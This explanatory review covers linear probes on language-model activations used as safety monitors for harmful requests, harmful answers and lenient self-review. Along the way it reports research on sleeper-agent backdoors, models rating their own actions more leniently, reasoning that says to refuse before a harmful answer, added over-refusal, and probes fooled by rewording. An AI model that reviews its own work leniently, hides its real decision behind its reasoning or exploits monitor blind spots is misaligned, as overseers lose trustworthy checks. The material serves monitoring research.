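# Linear Probes for Predicting Harmful Generation and Lenient Self-Review in Language Models

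## What a linear probe measures and what it is asked to predict

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text or an image. The probe uses these numbers to estimate some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or whether a prompt is a request for something dangerous. Researchers first used probes to study what networks represent. Developers of large language models now also use them as safety monitors, since a probe reuses numbers the model already computes and adds very little computation.

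A developer would want to predict whether a model will produce harmful content and whether it will judge its own output too leniently when asked to check it. Whether a probe can help with either prediction depends on which activations it reads and on the labels in its training data.

### From text to activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, so that in "How can I kill a Python process?" the vector at "process" can include information from "Python". A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's vector separately.

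Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total at each token is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write this as a sum. Without the normalisation steps, one layer does the following:

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

The vector after layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of twenty attention blocks and twenty MLPs. In probing, an activation is usually this vector at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, it has 4,096 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

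This additive design is part of why linear probes are a natural choice. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that every layer reads from through a linear projection and writes back to by addition. A linear probe reads the stream much as the model's next layer does. The paper also shows that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. No single coordinate has a privileged meaning, so the probe must weigh all of them together. A probe works well when the property of interest varies along a direction in that space. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts lie along such directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

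In a model that writes from left to right, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If a developer pastes an answer into the same place in the same conversation, the model computes the same activations (up to rounding) as it would have while writing that answer. This matters for self-review because any internal sign that a text is the model's own must come from the wording of the text or from the markers that assign it to the assistant's turn.

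### Building a probe

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes a simple probe for harmful requests. Tsatsos trained it on the 450 prompts of XSTest, a public test set with 250 safe and 200 unsafe questions. The safe and unsafe questions deliberately share alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos ran each prompt through the model, recorded the residual stream after a given layer and averaged it over the last eight tokens. This gave one vector per prompt, labeled safe or unsafe. Tsatsos then used logistic regression to find the offset and the weight for each coordinate that best reproduced the labels, leaving the language model's own weights unchanged.

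The fitted probe is a single formula:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here h is the activation, w the vector of weights, b the offset, and w·h the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, and that h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The score is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of about 0.82. A monitor flags this prompt if its threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. Only movement along w changes the score, which is why the activation (3, −4) also scores 1.5 despite being far from (2, −1).

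The figure of 0.82 is a probability only to the extent that new prompts resemble the training prompts. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B also has 4,096 weights but only a few hundred examples to fit them on, so it can reproduce almost any set of training labels, including random ones. The standard precautions are to penalise large weights during fitting and to test the probe on prompts left out of training. Tsatsos also held out whole groups of related prompts, so that the training set contained no prompts from a test question's own group, which would share its alarming words.

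Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. Tsatsos tried every layer and picked the best using only the training prompts, because using the test prompts to pick it would make the result look better than it is. For Llama-3.1-8B, the selected layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which group was held out.

The choice of token can change what the probe measures. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* presents evidence that models represent the harmfulness of an instruction and their own tendency to refuse it along two different directions. According to the researchers' online summary, activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that close the user's turn, they cluster by whether the model refuses or accepts. A harmful instruction that the model accepts clusters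 with the harmful instructions at the earlier position and with the accepted ones at the later position.

A simpler method than logistic regression for finding a direction is to subtract the mean activation of the harmless examples from the mean activation of the harmful examples. If the harmful mean is (2, 0) and the harmless mean is (0, −1), the difference-of-means direction is (2, 1). The activation (2, −1) scores 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. The midpoint between the means scores 1.5, so this activation falls on the harmful side. The method has no weights to fit and needs little data, but it does not account for how widely each class spreads or how the coordinates vary together, as logistic regression can.

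A linear probe can still work very well. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. The detector was the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts where the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous and on prompts where it answers "no". It identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, though none of the prompts used to build it needed to contain the trigger.

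### Thresholds and metrics

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.0. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

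A monitor in use needs a threshold, but AUROC does not depend on one. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. With the threshold at 0.5, the toy probe has a recall of two thirds and a false-positive rate of one third. Raising the threshold to 0.65 removes the false alarm without reducing recall. Lowering it to 0.35 instead catches every harmful prompt but keeps the false alarm.

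When harmful requests are rare, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can be wrong about most of the requests it flags. If a million requests include 1,000 harmful ones, a monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate raises 900 correct flags and 9,990 wrong ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. Many evaluations therefore fix a low false-positive rate and report recall at that rate.

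*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user prompts. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 on harmful requests in indirect wording, but at this threshold it flagged only 43% of them, and only 21% of the ones the model answered.

### Four different targets

The gap between 43% and 21% arises because "harmful request" and "request that gets an answer" are different labels. Studies of harm probes often conflate four prediction targets, and a probe that predicts one accurately may not predict the others accurately.

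| Target | What a label requires | Does the label depend on the model under study? |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful | A verdict on the prompt | No |
| The text is harmful | A verdict on a finished text or exchange, from any source | No |
| The model will answer harmfully | Answers sampled from that model and a verdict on each | Yes |
| The model will excuse its own answer | The model's answer, its rating of that answer as its own, and a reference rating | Yes |

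XSTest supplies labels for the request. They record what a well-calibrated model should refuse, and nobody needs to run a model to obtain them.

Labels for the text come from reading a completed output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes probes of this kind that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Each training example is an exchange between a user and an assistant with a single label, but the probe has to score every token as the answer streams out. The researchers average the scores over a sliding window of tokens and weight the training loss towards the tokens that matter most. This lets the probe confidently classify the opening of an exchange as harmless even if later text makes the exchange harmful. That is sensible for a filter that scores text as it appears, but it means the training does not require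 the probe to predict harm that has yet to appear in the text.

Predicting whether a model will give a harmful answer is harder than detecting a harmful request. Karne drew eight responses to each of 647 harmful requests from Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight Google model, and had a judge pipeline classify each response as complied, refused or deflected. A request counted as answered if at least one response complied. With the requests in their original wording, the model answered 60 of the 647. Predicting a harmful answer to every request would therefore have been wrong for the other 587. A perfect detector of harmful requests that gave all 647 the same high score would have an AUROC of 0.5 at distinguishing the answered requests from the rest.

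Labels of this sort depend on the rule for counting a request as answered. If the rule is "at least once in eight attempts", a request that the model complies with one time in ten has a 57% chance of being counted. Compliance also doesn't always produce a harmful answer. Karne examined 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording, and two independent graders both found a harmful answer for 297 of them. The labels can also become outdated, because a new model or another round of safety training can change which requests get answered, even though the judgment of the request itself stays the same.

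To forecast whether a model will excuse its own answer, a researcher needs at least two ratings of the same output. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) have a model rate an action, such as a code change or a decision to forward an email, often on a scale from 0 to 10. In the baseline format, the action appears in the user's turn of a fresh conversation. In the other formats, the model rates the action in the same response that contains it, or in a new turn after an earlier assistant turn that contains it. The researchers also vary whether the action was generated by the model under study (on-policy) or came from another source (off-policy). These ratings could serve as labels for a probe, which would have to read the activations after the answer is complete and before the model states its rating.

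Only the last two targets concern what the model will do. The first two are facts about a text, and a probe for them uses the model to classify that text. Such a probe may still predict behaviour to some degree, because models refuse many harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, but this correlation needs to be measured in each case.

*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports separate probes for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment, meaning whether a model generally describes itself as harmful or harmless. AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 for the behaviour probes and stayed above 0.9 from layer 8 onward for the self-assessment probes. Neither set of labels measures how leniently a model reviews a particular answer.

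### Two ways to define leniency

A self-review is lenient if it is more favorable than some standard, and researchers use two standards. One is the judgment of a human expert, a different model, or, for code, a test suite. The other is the same model's rating of the same output in a neutral context, where nothing marks the output as its own.

In a hypothetical example, an outside judge rates an output 8 out of 10 for harm. The model rates the same output 7 in a neutral context and 3 when the conversation presents it as the model's own work.

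- Total error: 8 − 3 = 5
- Part due to attribution: 7 − 3 = 4
- Part due to general misjudgement: 8 − 7 = 1

Khullar and colleagues call the attribution part self-attribution bias. They distinguish it from self-preference, a model's tendency to pick its own output when choosing among alternatives. A model may have good reason to prefer its own output, because that output may be better. Quality can't explain self-attribution bias, because the action is held fixed and only its presentation changes.

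The two definitions can disagree about a single case. If the outside judge rates the harm 8 and the model rates it 3 in both contexts, the total error is 5 but the attribution part is zero, because the model's rating is equally low whoever the author is. If the outside judge's rating is 3 and the model's is 7 in a neutral context but 3 when the text is presented as its own, attribution has moved the model's rating by 4 points and made it match the judge's. A probe trained on total-error labels would learn to call the first case lenient but not the second, while a probe trained on attribution labels would learn the reverse.

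An outside judge can be wrong, and if it is a language model, it may miss the same problems as the model under review. The neutral rating needs no outside judge, but it cannot reveal an error that the model makes in every context. Ratings of the same output also vary, so a gap of a point or two from a single rating may be noise, and a usable label needs repeated ratings. For ratings of correctness, the sign of the gap flips, because a lenient review scores too high.

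### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe that predicts a property well shows that the property can be decoded from the activations, but the model may not use that information. Early studies largely assumed that it did, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the term "probe" in work on image-recognition networks. It compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network, which measure the network without changing it. In an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. The information was already in the image, and the random layers made it easier to extract.

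The probe may also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by training probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. They named the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the more flexible one. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task but differed greatly in how much they could memorise, which is a main argument for keeping probes linear.

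Belinkov noted that assigning random labels to words suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend this control to whole sentences. Harmfulness is a property of whole requests and answers. Later work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe seems likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations taken from models' step-by-step reasoning, where the suspected shortcut is position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels outperform this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another. For harm probes, the obvious possible shortcut is vocabulary, so Tsatsos also trained a classifier on the words of the prompt alone.

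Even a selective probe can detect information that does not help the network do its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense still reached 82.8% accuracy on one such network, compared with 82.9% on a network trained on the same amount of data with mixed tenses (chance was 50%). Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the researchers started a network of the same design from random vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%.

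The same could be true of harm. The activations may clearly separate harmful from harmless requests even if the model's decision to answer depends on something else. Testing this requires changing the activations and observing how the model responds. A probe can be used for monitoring without this test, as long as the correlation holds. Barez and colleagues therefore consider probes suitable for early detection and triage, but not for verdicts on a model's alignment or safety. They add that a probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

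## Accuracy in detecting harmful text and forecasting harmful answers

Researchers usually evaluate a harm probe by counting its errors on labeled examples left out of training. The difficulty of this test depends on when the probe scores the text. When the text is finished, all the evidence is available. Halfway through an answer, the probe has to predict from the first half whether the rest will be harmful, and at the end of the prompt it has to make that prediction for the whole answer.

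Many of these studies report F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 depends on the threshold and on how common harmful cases are. If half the test prompts are harmful, a monitor that flags everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 67%. If three quarters are harmful, the same monitor scores 86%. F1 figures from different test sets are therefore hard to compare, and each needs its own baseline.

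### Detection in existing text

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) used labeled texts to train a classifier that separates harmful from harmless text based on Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the last token after the final layer. The classifier's F1 score was 99.1% on the WildJailbreak benchmark, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0.

The classifier is a six-layer neural network with 12.6 million parameters by the paper's count, not a linear probe, which would have 4,097 parameters on the same activation. The paper concludes that safety information is "organized in linearly separable form", but it reports no linear probe for comparison, so its results do not test this. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* addresses the claim more directly, reporting that a linear classifier on one layer separates safe from unsafe text, including in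 16 languages other than English.

The 99.1% comes from an easy test. Khatri and colleagues used only the plain prompts in WildJailbreak, about 100,000 of them, and left out those written to disguise their purpose. They drew both the training and test prompts from this pool, so the two sets are very similar. AEGIS also tests for harmful requests, and its labels cover 12 kinds of hazard. BeaverTails pairs questions with answers and labels whether each answer is safe, so it tests for harmful text rather than harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B wrote none of those answers, so none of the three scores measures how well a probe predicts what the model itself would write.

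The paper also compares its classifier with text guards, which are separate language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. On AEGIS, the classifier scored 83.5%, slightly above the 81.9% of WildGuard, a guard with 7 billion parameters. On BeaverTails, it scored slightly below WildGuard's 84.4% and further below GPT-4's 86.1%. The comparison somewhat favors the classifier because the researchers trained it on each benchmark's training data and took the guards' scores from other papers. The classifier's clearest advantage is speed. It ran in under a millisecond, while generating a response typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

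Whether a harm probe needs a network of this size is a question that Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, can answer better, because they trained linear and nonlinear probes on the same activations. A linear probe adds up a separate contribution from each coordinate. If texts were harmful whenever two coordinates had the same sign, no weighted sum of the two could separate them from the harmless ones, but the product of the two coordinates could. The researchers therefore extended the linear score with higher powers:

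score = b + w·z + Σ λ(u·z)² + further terms up to the fifth power

Here z is the activation averaged over all tokens of the prompt, each u is a learned direction, and each λ is a learned weight. Each power has 64 such directions. The researchers trained the terms one power at a time and froze the earlier ones, so dropping the higher terms leaves exactly the ordinary linear probe. A monitor can therefore compute the higher terms only when the linear score is close to the threshold. This was roughly as accurate as the full polynomial and took little more compute than the linear probe.

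The training data was WildGuardMix, a set of about 87,000 labeled prompts, many of them adversarial. The target was the harmfulness of the request. The table gives F1 in percent, first on prompts held out from the training set and then on the dataset's separate test set of 1,700 prompts.

| Model | Linear probe, held-out training prompts | Linear probe, test set | Polynomial, test set | Gain from the extra terms |
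|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B (base) | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The polynomial's extra terms never raise the average score by more than 1.35 points, while the linear probe scores 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on held-out training prompts. The gains are larger in some categories. On Gemma, the polynomial is almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on requests about individuals' private information and on requests involving social stereotypes.

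Performance fell further on datasets that other groups had labeled. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts of which about 7% are toxic, the linear probe found 79% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the others. Because toxic prompts are so rare, only a third of its flags were correct. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, it flagged 33% of the permitted texts. Some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful, because a probe learns its training set's policy along with any more general notion of harm. ToxicChat labels a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but the nonlinear probes trained on WildGuardMix flagged it, a decision Oldfield and colleagues consider reasonable.

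On the WildGuardMix test set, a linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.9%, about the same as GPT-4o mini (86.6%) and well above the text guard Llama Guard 3 (76.9%). The researchers caution that they did not train the larger models on this dataset or put much work into the instructions they gave them.

### Warnings while the model is answering

*AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that produces a new score at every token as the answer appears, because scoring a finished answer is too late if the user has already read it. The monitor reads activations from a single layer, compresses each one to 128 numbers with a fixed projection, and computes three linear scores from them, using only 387 trained parameters in total.

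The hazard score predicts whether harm is about to begin. It is trained on FineHarm, a dataset that marks where harm begins in an answer. A token gets a positive label if that point is at most 16 tokens ahead. If harm begins at token 50, for example, the label is positive at token 40 but negative at token 20, which is too early, and at token 60, where harm has already begun.

The support score estimates whether the text looks like safe, supportive help. The monitor subtracts this score to help prevent alarms on emotionally intense but appropriate answers. The residual score depends on how far the current activation has moved from the activation for the prompt. The researchers trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, with the goal of scoring the unsafe answer higher.

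The monitor combines the scores and smooths the result over time:

raw score = hazard − α × support + β × residual

running score = 0.3 × raw score + 0.7 × previous running score

If the running score is 1.0 and the next raw score is 3.0, the new running score is 1.6. One unusual token therefore has limited influence on the running score, much less than a sustained rise in raw scores.

The main accuracy tests use the running score at the end of a completed response, so they do not measure forecasting. The responses come from two datasets whose harm is often implicit, and neither dataset supplied the harm examples for training. With activations from Qwen3-8B, AUROC was 0.71 on DiaSafety, a set of conversations, and 0.86 on Harmful Advice. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the strongest text guard that works token by token, scored 0.68 and 0.82, and the confidence intervals overlap on both datasets. On Harmful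 Advice, the hazard score alone reached 0.69 and adding the support score raised this to 0.84, so much of the accuracy there came from recognising supportive text.

A separate test measured how soon the monitor raises an alarm. The researchers gave the models harmful requests and told them to answer directly and without refusing. They set the alarm threshold so that at most 10% of safe answers from the training source would trigger an alarm. On 320 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, the monitor raised an alarm within eight tokens for 57.5% of Qwen's answers and within 64 tokens for 64.4%. The figures for a small Gemma 4 model were 34.4% and 46.6%. Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 10.6% of Qwen's answers and 32.8% of Gemma's within 64 tokens.

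These figures count alarms on harmful requests, whether or not the answer turned out to be harmful. The request sets contain no harmless prompts, so they do not show how often the monitor would raise false alarms on similar but innocent requests. The text guards also ran at their default thresholds, which may give them a much lower false-positive rate. Almost nine in ten of the alarms on Qwen came within the first eight tokens, so the monitor may be responding mostly to the request. The monitor more clearly saves time, increasing Qwen's response time by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

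### Forecasts from partial reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a monitor more time and more material. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether a linear probe on this reasoning can predict if the final answer will be safe. All their prompts were harmful, so the probe could not predict safety just by recognising harmful requests.

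The researchers had each model reason about a prompt, and they split the reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning off and made the model answer from that point. An automated judge supplied with each benchmark labeled every answer as safe or unsafe, so the labels describe the model's own behavior, including what it would have written had it stopped reasoning earlier. To build the probe, the researchers took the final-layer activation at the last token of each sentence, reduced it to 50 numbers with principal component analysis (which keeps the directions along which the data vary most), and fitted a logistic regression. They tested the probe on new prompts from the same benchmark as the training prompts.

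Up to three quarters of the answers were unsafe, so the researchers treated safe answers as the positive class. The table shows results on the StrongReject benchmark. It gives F1 and PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. The text classifiers read the written reasoning. They include GPT-4.1-nano, a model fine-tuned for the task, and the benchmark's own harm classifier. The table shows the best score among them.

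| Reasoning model | Probe F1 | Best text classifier F1 | Probe PR-AUC | Best text classifier PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 69.1 | 52.1 | 73.3 | 58.7 |
| s1.1-14B | 54.8 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| s1.1-32B | 75.1 | 66.6 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.3 | 44.0 | 52.7 | 53.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.0 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 61.1 |

A classifier that guessed at random in proportion to the training labels scored between 14 and 45, depending on the model. The probe had the highest F1 for all five models, but it clearly led in PR-AUC for only two and fell well behind on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Where the probe had no clear lead in PR-AUC, part of its F1 advantage may come from a better-placed threshold, since the researchers fitted the probe to these data while the benchmark classifiers used preset cut-offs.

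In a smaller comparison, the researchers tested the full GPT-4.1 model, the probe and a group of graduate students on the same 60 cases. They trained the probe on 100 examples and included the same 100 in GPT-4.1's prompt. The probe had the highest F1. Students who had studied the labeled examples did worse than students who had not, and in interviews they described relying on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

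The written reasoning can mislead a reader. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the request was illegal and that it should not help, then gave the harmful instructions anyway. Chan and colleagues conclude that the text is often an unfaithful account of what determines the answer. The probe probably also benefits from using the final-layer activation after the last sentence of the reasoning. The model computes its next token from this activation, so the activation may already contain information about how the answer will begin, which a text reader lacks.

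This second explanation is less convincing for forecasts made well before the answer. For s1.1-7B, a probe applied to the activation after 30 to 40 sentences predicted the answer 50 sentences later with an F1 of about 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, the F1 was about 35 to 40. Probes trained only on complete reasoning did better on partial reasoning than probes trained specifically for forecasting. The researchers suggest that the model's response is largely determined early on.

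In another test, F1 rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The starting value suggests that the prompt alone makes some answers predictable. Predictions became reliable after about half of the reasoning.

This study also gives a reason to prefer linear probes when labels are scarce. The linear probe outperformed a small neural network at every training size from 50 to 2,000 examples, and with only 50 examples the network failed to identify any safe answers. The study tested only open models fine-tuned for reasoning without further safety training, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to models with such training.

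### Forecasts from the prompt

The earliest useful forecast comes when the model has read the prompt but written nothing. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built such a forecast into a system called SafeSwitch. They reasoned that a harmful answer requires both a harmful request and a model that complies with it, so they trained a separate classifier for each condition and multiplied the two probabilities:

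p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(compliance)

If a request is harmful with probability 0.9 and the model will comply with probability 0.3, the product is 0.27, which is below the system's threshold of 0.5, so the system does not intervene. If the probability of compliance is 0.8, the product is 0.72 and the system intervenes. Estimating the two probabilities separately fits the evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. Han and colleagues also found that, in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the boundary between safe and unsafe requests was nearly perpendicular to the boundary between refused and answered requests.

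The training data came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests in 45 categories. For each request, GPT-4 wrote a harmless version with the same sentence structure, so that style would not reveal the label. The full set, which also included some reading-comprehension questions, had 11,000 prompts, and the researchers used 80% for training and 20% for testing. The compliance labels record whether the model under study complied with each request, but the paper does not specify who or what judged this. It also does not specify whether different wordings of the same request were kept together in either the training or the test set, so the test prompts may closely resemble the training prompts.

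The combined classifier reached an F1 above 85% using the last prompt token in the last few layers. Its two parts are not linear either, because each is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers did, however, report a linear version here, which predicted harmful answers in a single step from the final layer. It scored 84.2%, compared with 86.2% for the best of six larger networks.

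Llama-3.1-8B complied with 58% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench. If the same rate held in the test set, a perfect detector of harmful requests with no information about compliance would have 100% recall, 58% precision and an F1 of about 74%. The linear version's F1 of 84.2% is well above this, so it seems to capture something about the model's behavior. Part of that margin could come from learning which topics the model tends to answer, since compliance varied considerably between categories.

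Scoring after the model had written a few tokens made the harmful-request classifier worse, since the new tokens were not part of the request, but made the compliance classifier better. Han and colleagues therefore took the request score from the prompt and the compliance score after three generated tokens. F1 then exceeded 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 87% for three other models. However, three tokens can already contain the start of a refusal, so the compliance score is no longer purely a forecast.

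The classifier missed a harmful task placed in a list after two harmless ones, and it missed a slangy request for a sign promoting Shinto, which SORRY-Bench counts as unsafe because it promotes a religion. It raised false alarms on "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?" and on a question about discrimination under Jim Crow.

When SafeSwitch predicts a harmful answer, it adds a trained adjustment to the model's output layer that makes refusal more likely. This reduced Llama-3.1-8B's compliance on SORRY-Bench from 58.1% to 6.6%. On TrustLLM, a benchmark that the classifiers were not trained on, the rate of harmful compliance fell from 19.2% to 7.6%. However, the model also refused more harmless requests that sound harmful, and its score on these requests fell from 73.5 to 62.5.

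Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies a similar idea to character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers instruct the model to show a trait in some responses and its opposite in others, then take the difference between the mean activations of the two sets as the trait's direction. To forecast a reply, they project the activation at the end of the prompt onto this direction. A larger projection predicts stronger expression of the trait.

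A language model produces the labels by rating how strongly each reply expresses the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the method to models without chat training, uses five pairs of opposite instructions for each trait, 20 questions to extract the direction and 20 different questions to test it. One of its instructions for "evil" describes a character whose only goal is the suffering of others. Evil in this sense is narrower than harmful generation, because a friendly, matter-of-fact answer explaining how to make a weapon could be very dangerous and still score low on evil.

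### Reusing a probe on a changed model

Developers replace their models often, and retraining a probe each time means collecting labels and activations again. Tsatsos tested whether retraining is necessary for probes that detect harmful requests. He trained a probe on each of four base models, then applied it unchanged to the developer's chat version of that model and to a distilled reasoning model made by fine-tuning the base model on text from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1.

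On XSTest, the base models' probes had AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931. Moving a probe to the distilled model changed its AUROC by −0.011 to +0.010, and moving it to the chat model changed it by −0.006 to +0.027. Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes had not been trained on any of these prompts. The changes in AUROC ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

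The probes stayed accurate even though the activations had changed considerably. Tsatsos measured the direction from the mean activation on safe prompts to the mean activation on unsafe prompts in each model. Distillation rotated this direction by 30° to 35°, and chat training rotated it by 17° to 34°. Control directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so this rotation was not specific to harmfulness.

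Simple geometry explains why a rotation of this size does little damage. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two equal round clouds in activation space. If the direction between them turns by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation, or 82% for 35°. In the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.930. Keeping 82% of that separation would give an AUROC of about 0.89, and the old probe's was 0.897. In all four distilled models, the old probe kept a larger fraction of the separation than cos θ, probably because part of the rotation was in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, which do not affect its score.

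A probe with a stable AUROC may still be too inaccurate to use as a filter. On XSTest, the probes outperformed the best classifier based only on the prompt's text by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.20 for the largest model. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts. The probes respond partly to how alarming a request sounds, which is also relevant to how they handle reworded requests.

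Thresholds transferred badly between datasets. Tsatsos set each threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. AUROC can't reveal this problem because it depends only on how prompts rank within a dataset. If every prompt in a new dataset scores two points lower, AUROC stays the same, but many harmful prompts drop below the old threshold. A developer can therefore often keep the probe's weights when the model changes, but needs labeled prompts from the new setting to choose the threshold and measure the false-positive rate.

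## What harm probes respond to when wording changes

A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts may be responding to what the prompts ask for, or only to the way people usually phrase harmful requests. Most test sets cannot show which, because their harmful prompts also sound harmful. Researchers have therefore written prompts that vary either the meaning or the wording while keeping the other fixed.

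### Sentence patterns and trigger words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of prompts while keeping their wording. Their probes read the final-layer activation at the last token of each prompt. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca or Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from public sets such as AdvBench. On held-out prompts from the same sources, the probes were over 98% accurate.

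The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in each harmful prompt with something harmless, keeping the prompt's grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that detects harm should classify the new prompts as harmless, but these probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them, depending on the model and training data.

GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the sentence patterns of the harmful originals. The table shows the probes' accuracy, in percent, on three versions of AdvBench.

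| Model | Original pattern, harmful | Original pattern, harmless | New pattern, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The prompts in the last two columns are equally harmless, so the gap comes from the phrasing. Individual words also affect the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest. Those questions contain alarming words. A Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original test sets, and usually above 95%. High accuracy on those sets is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond vocabulary.

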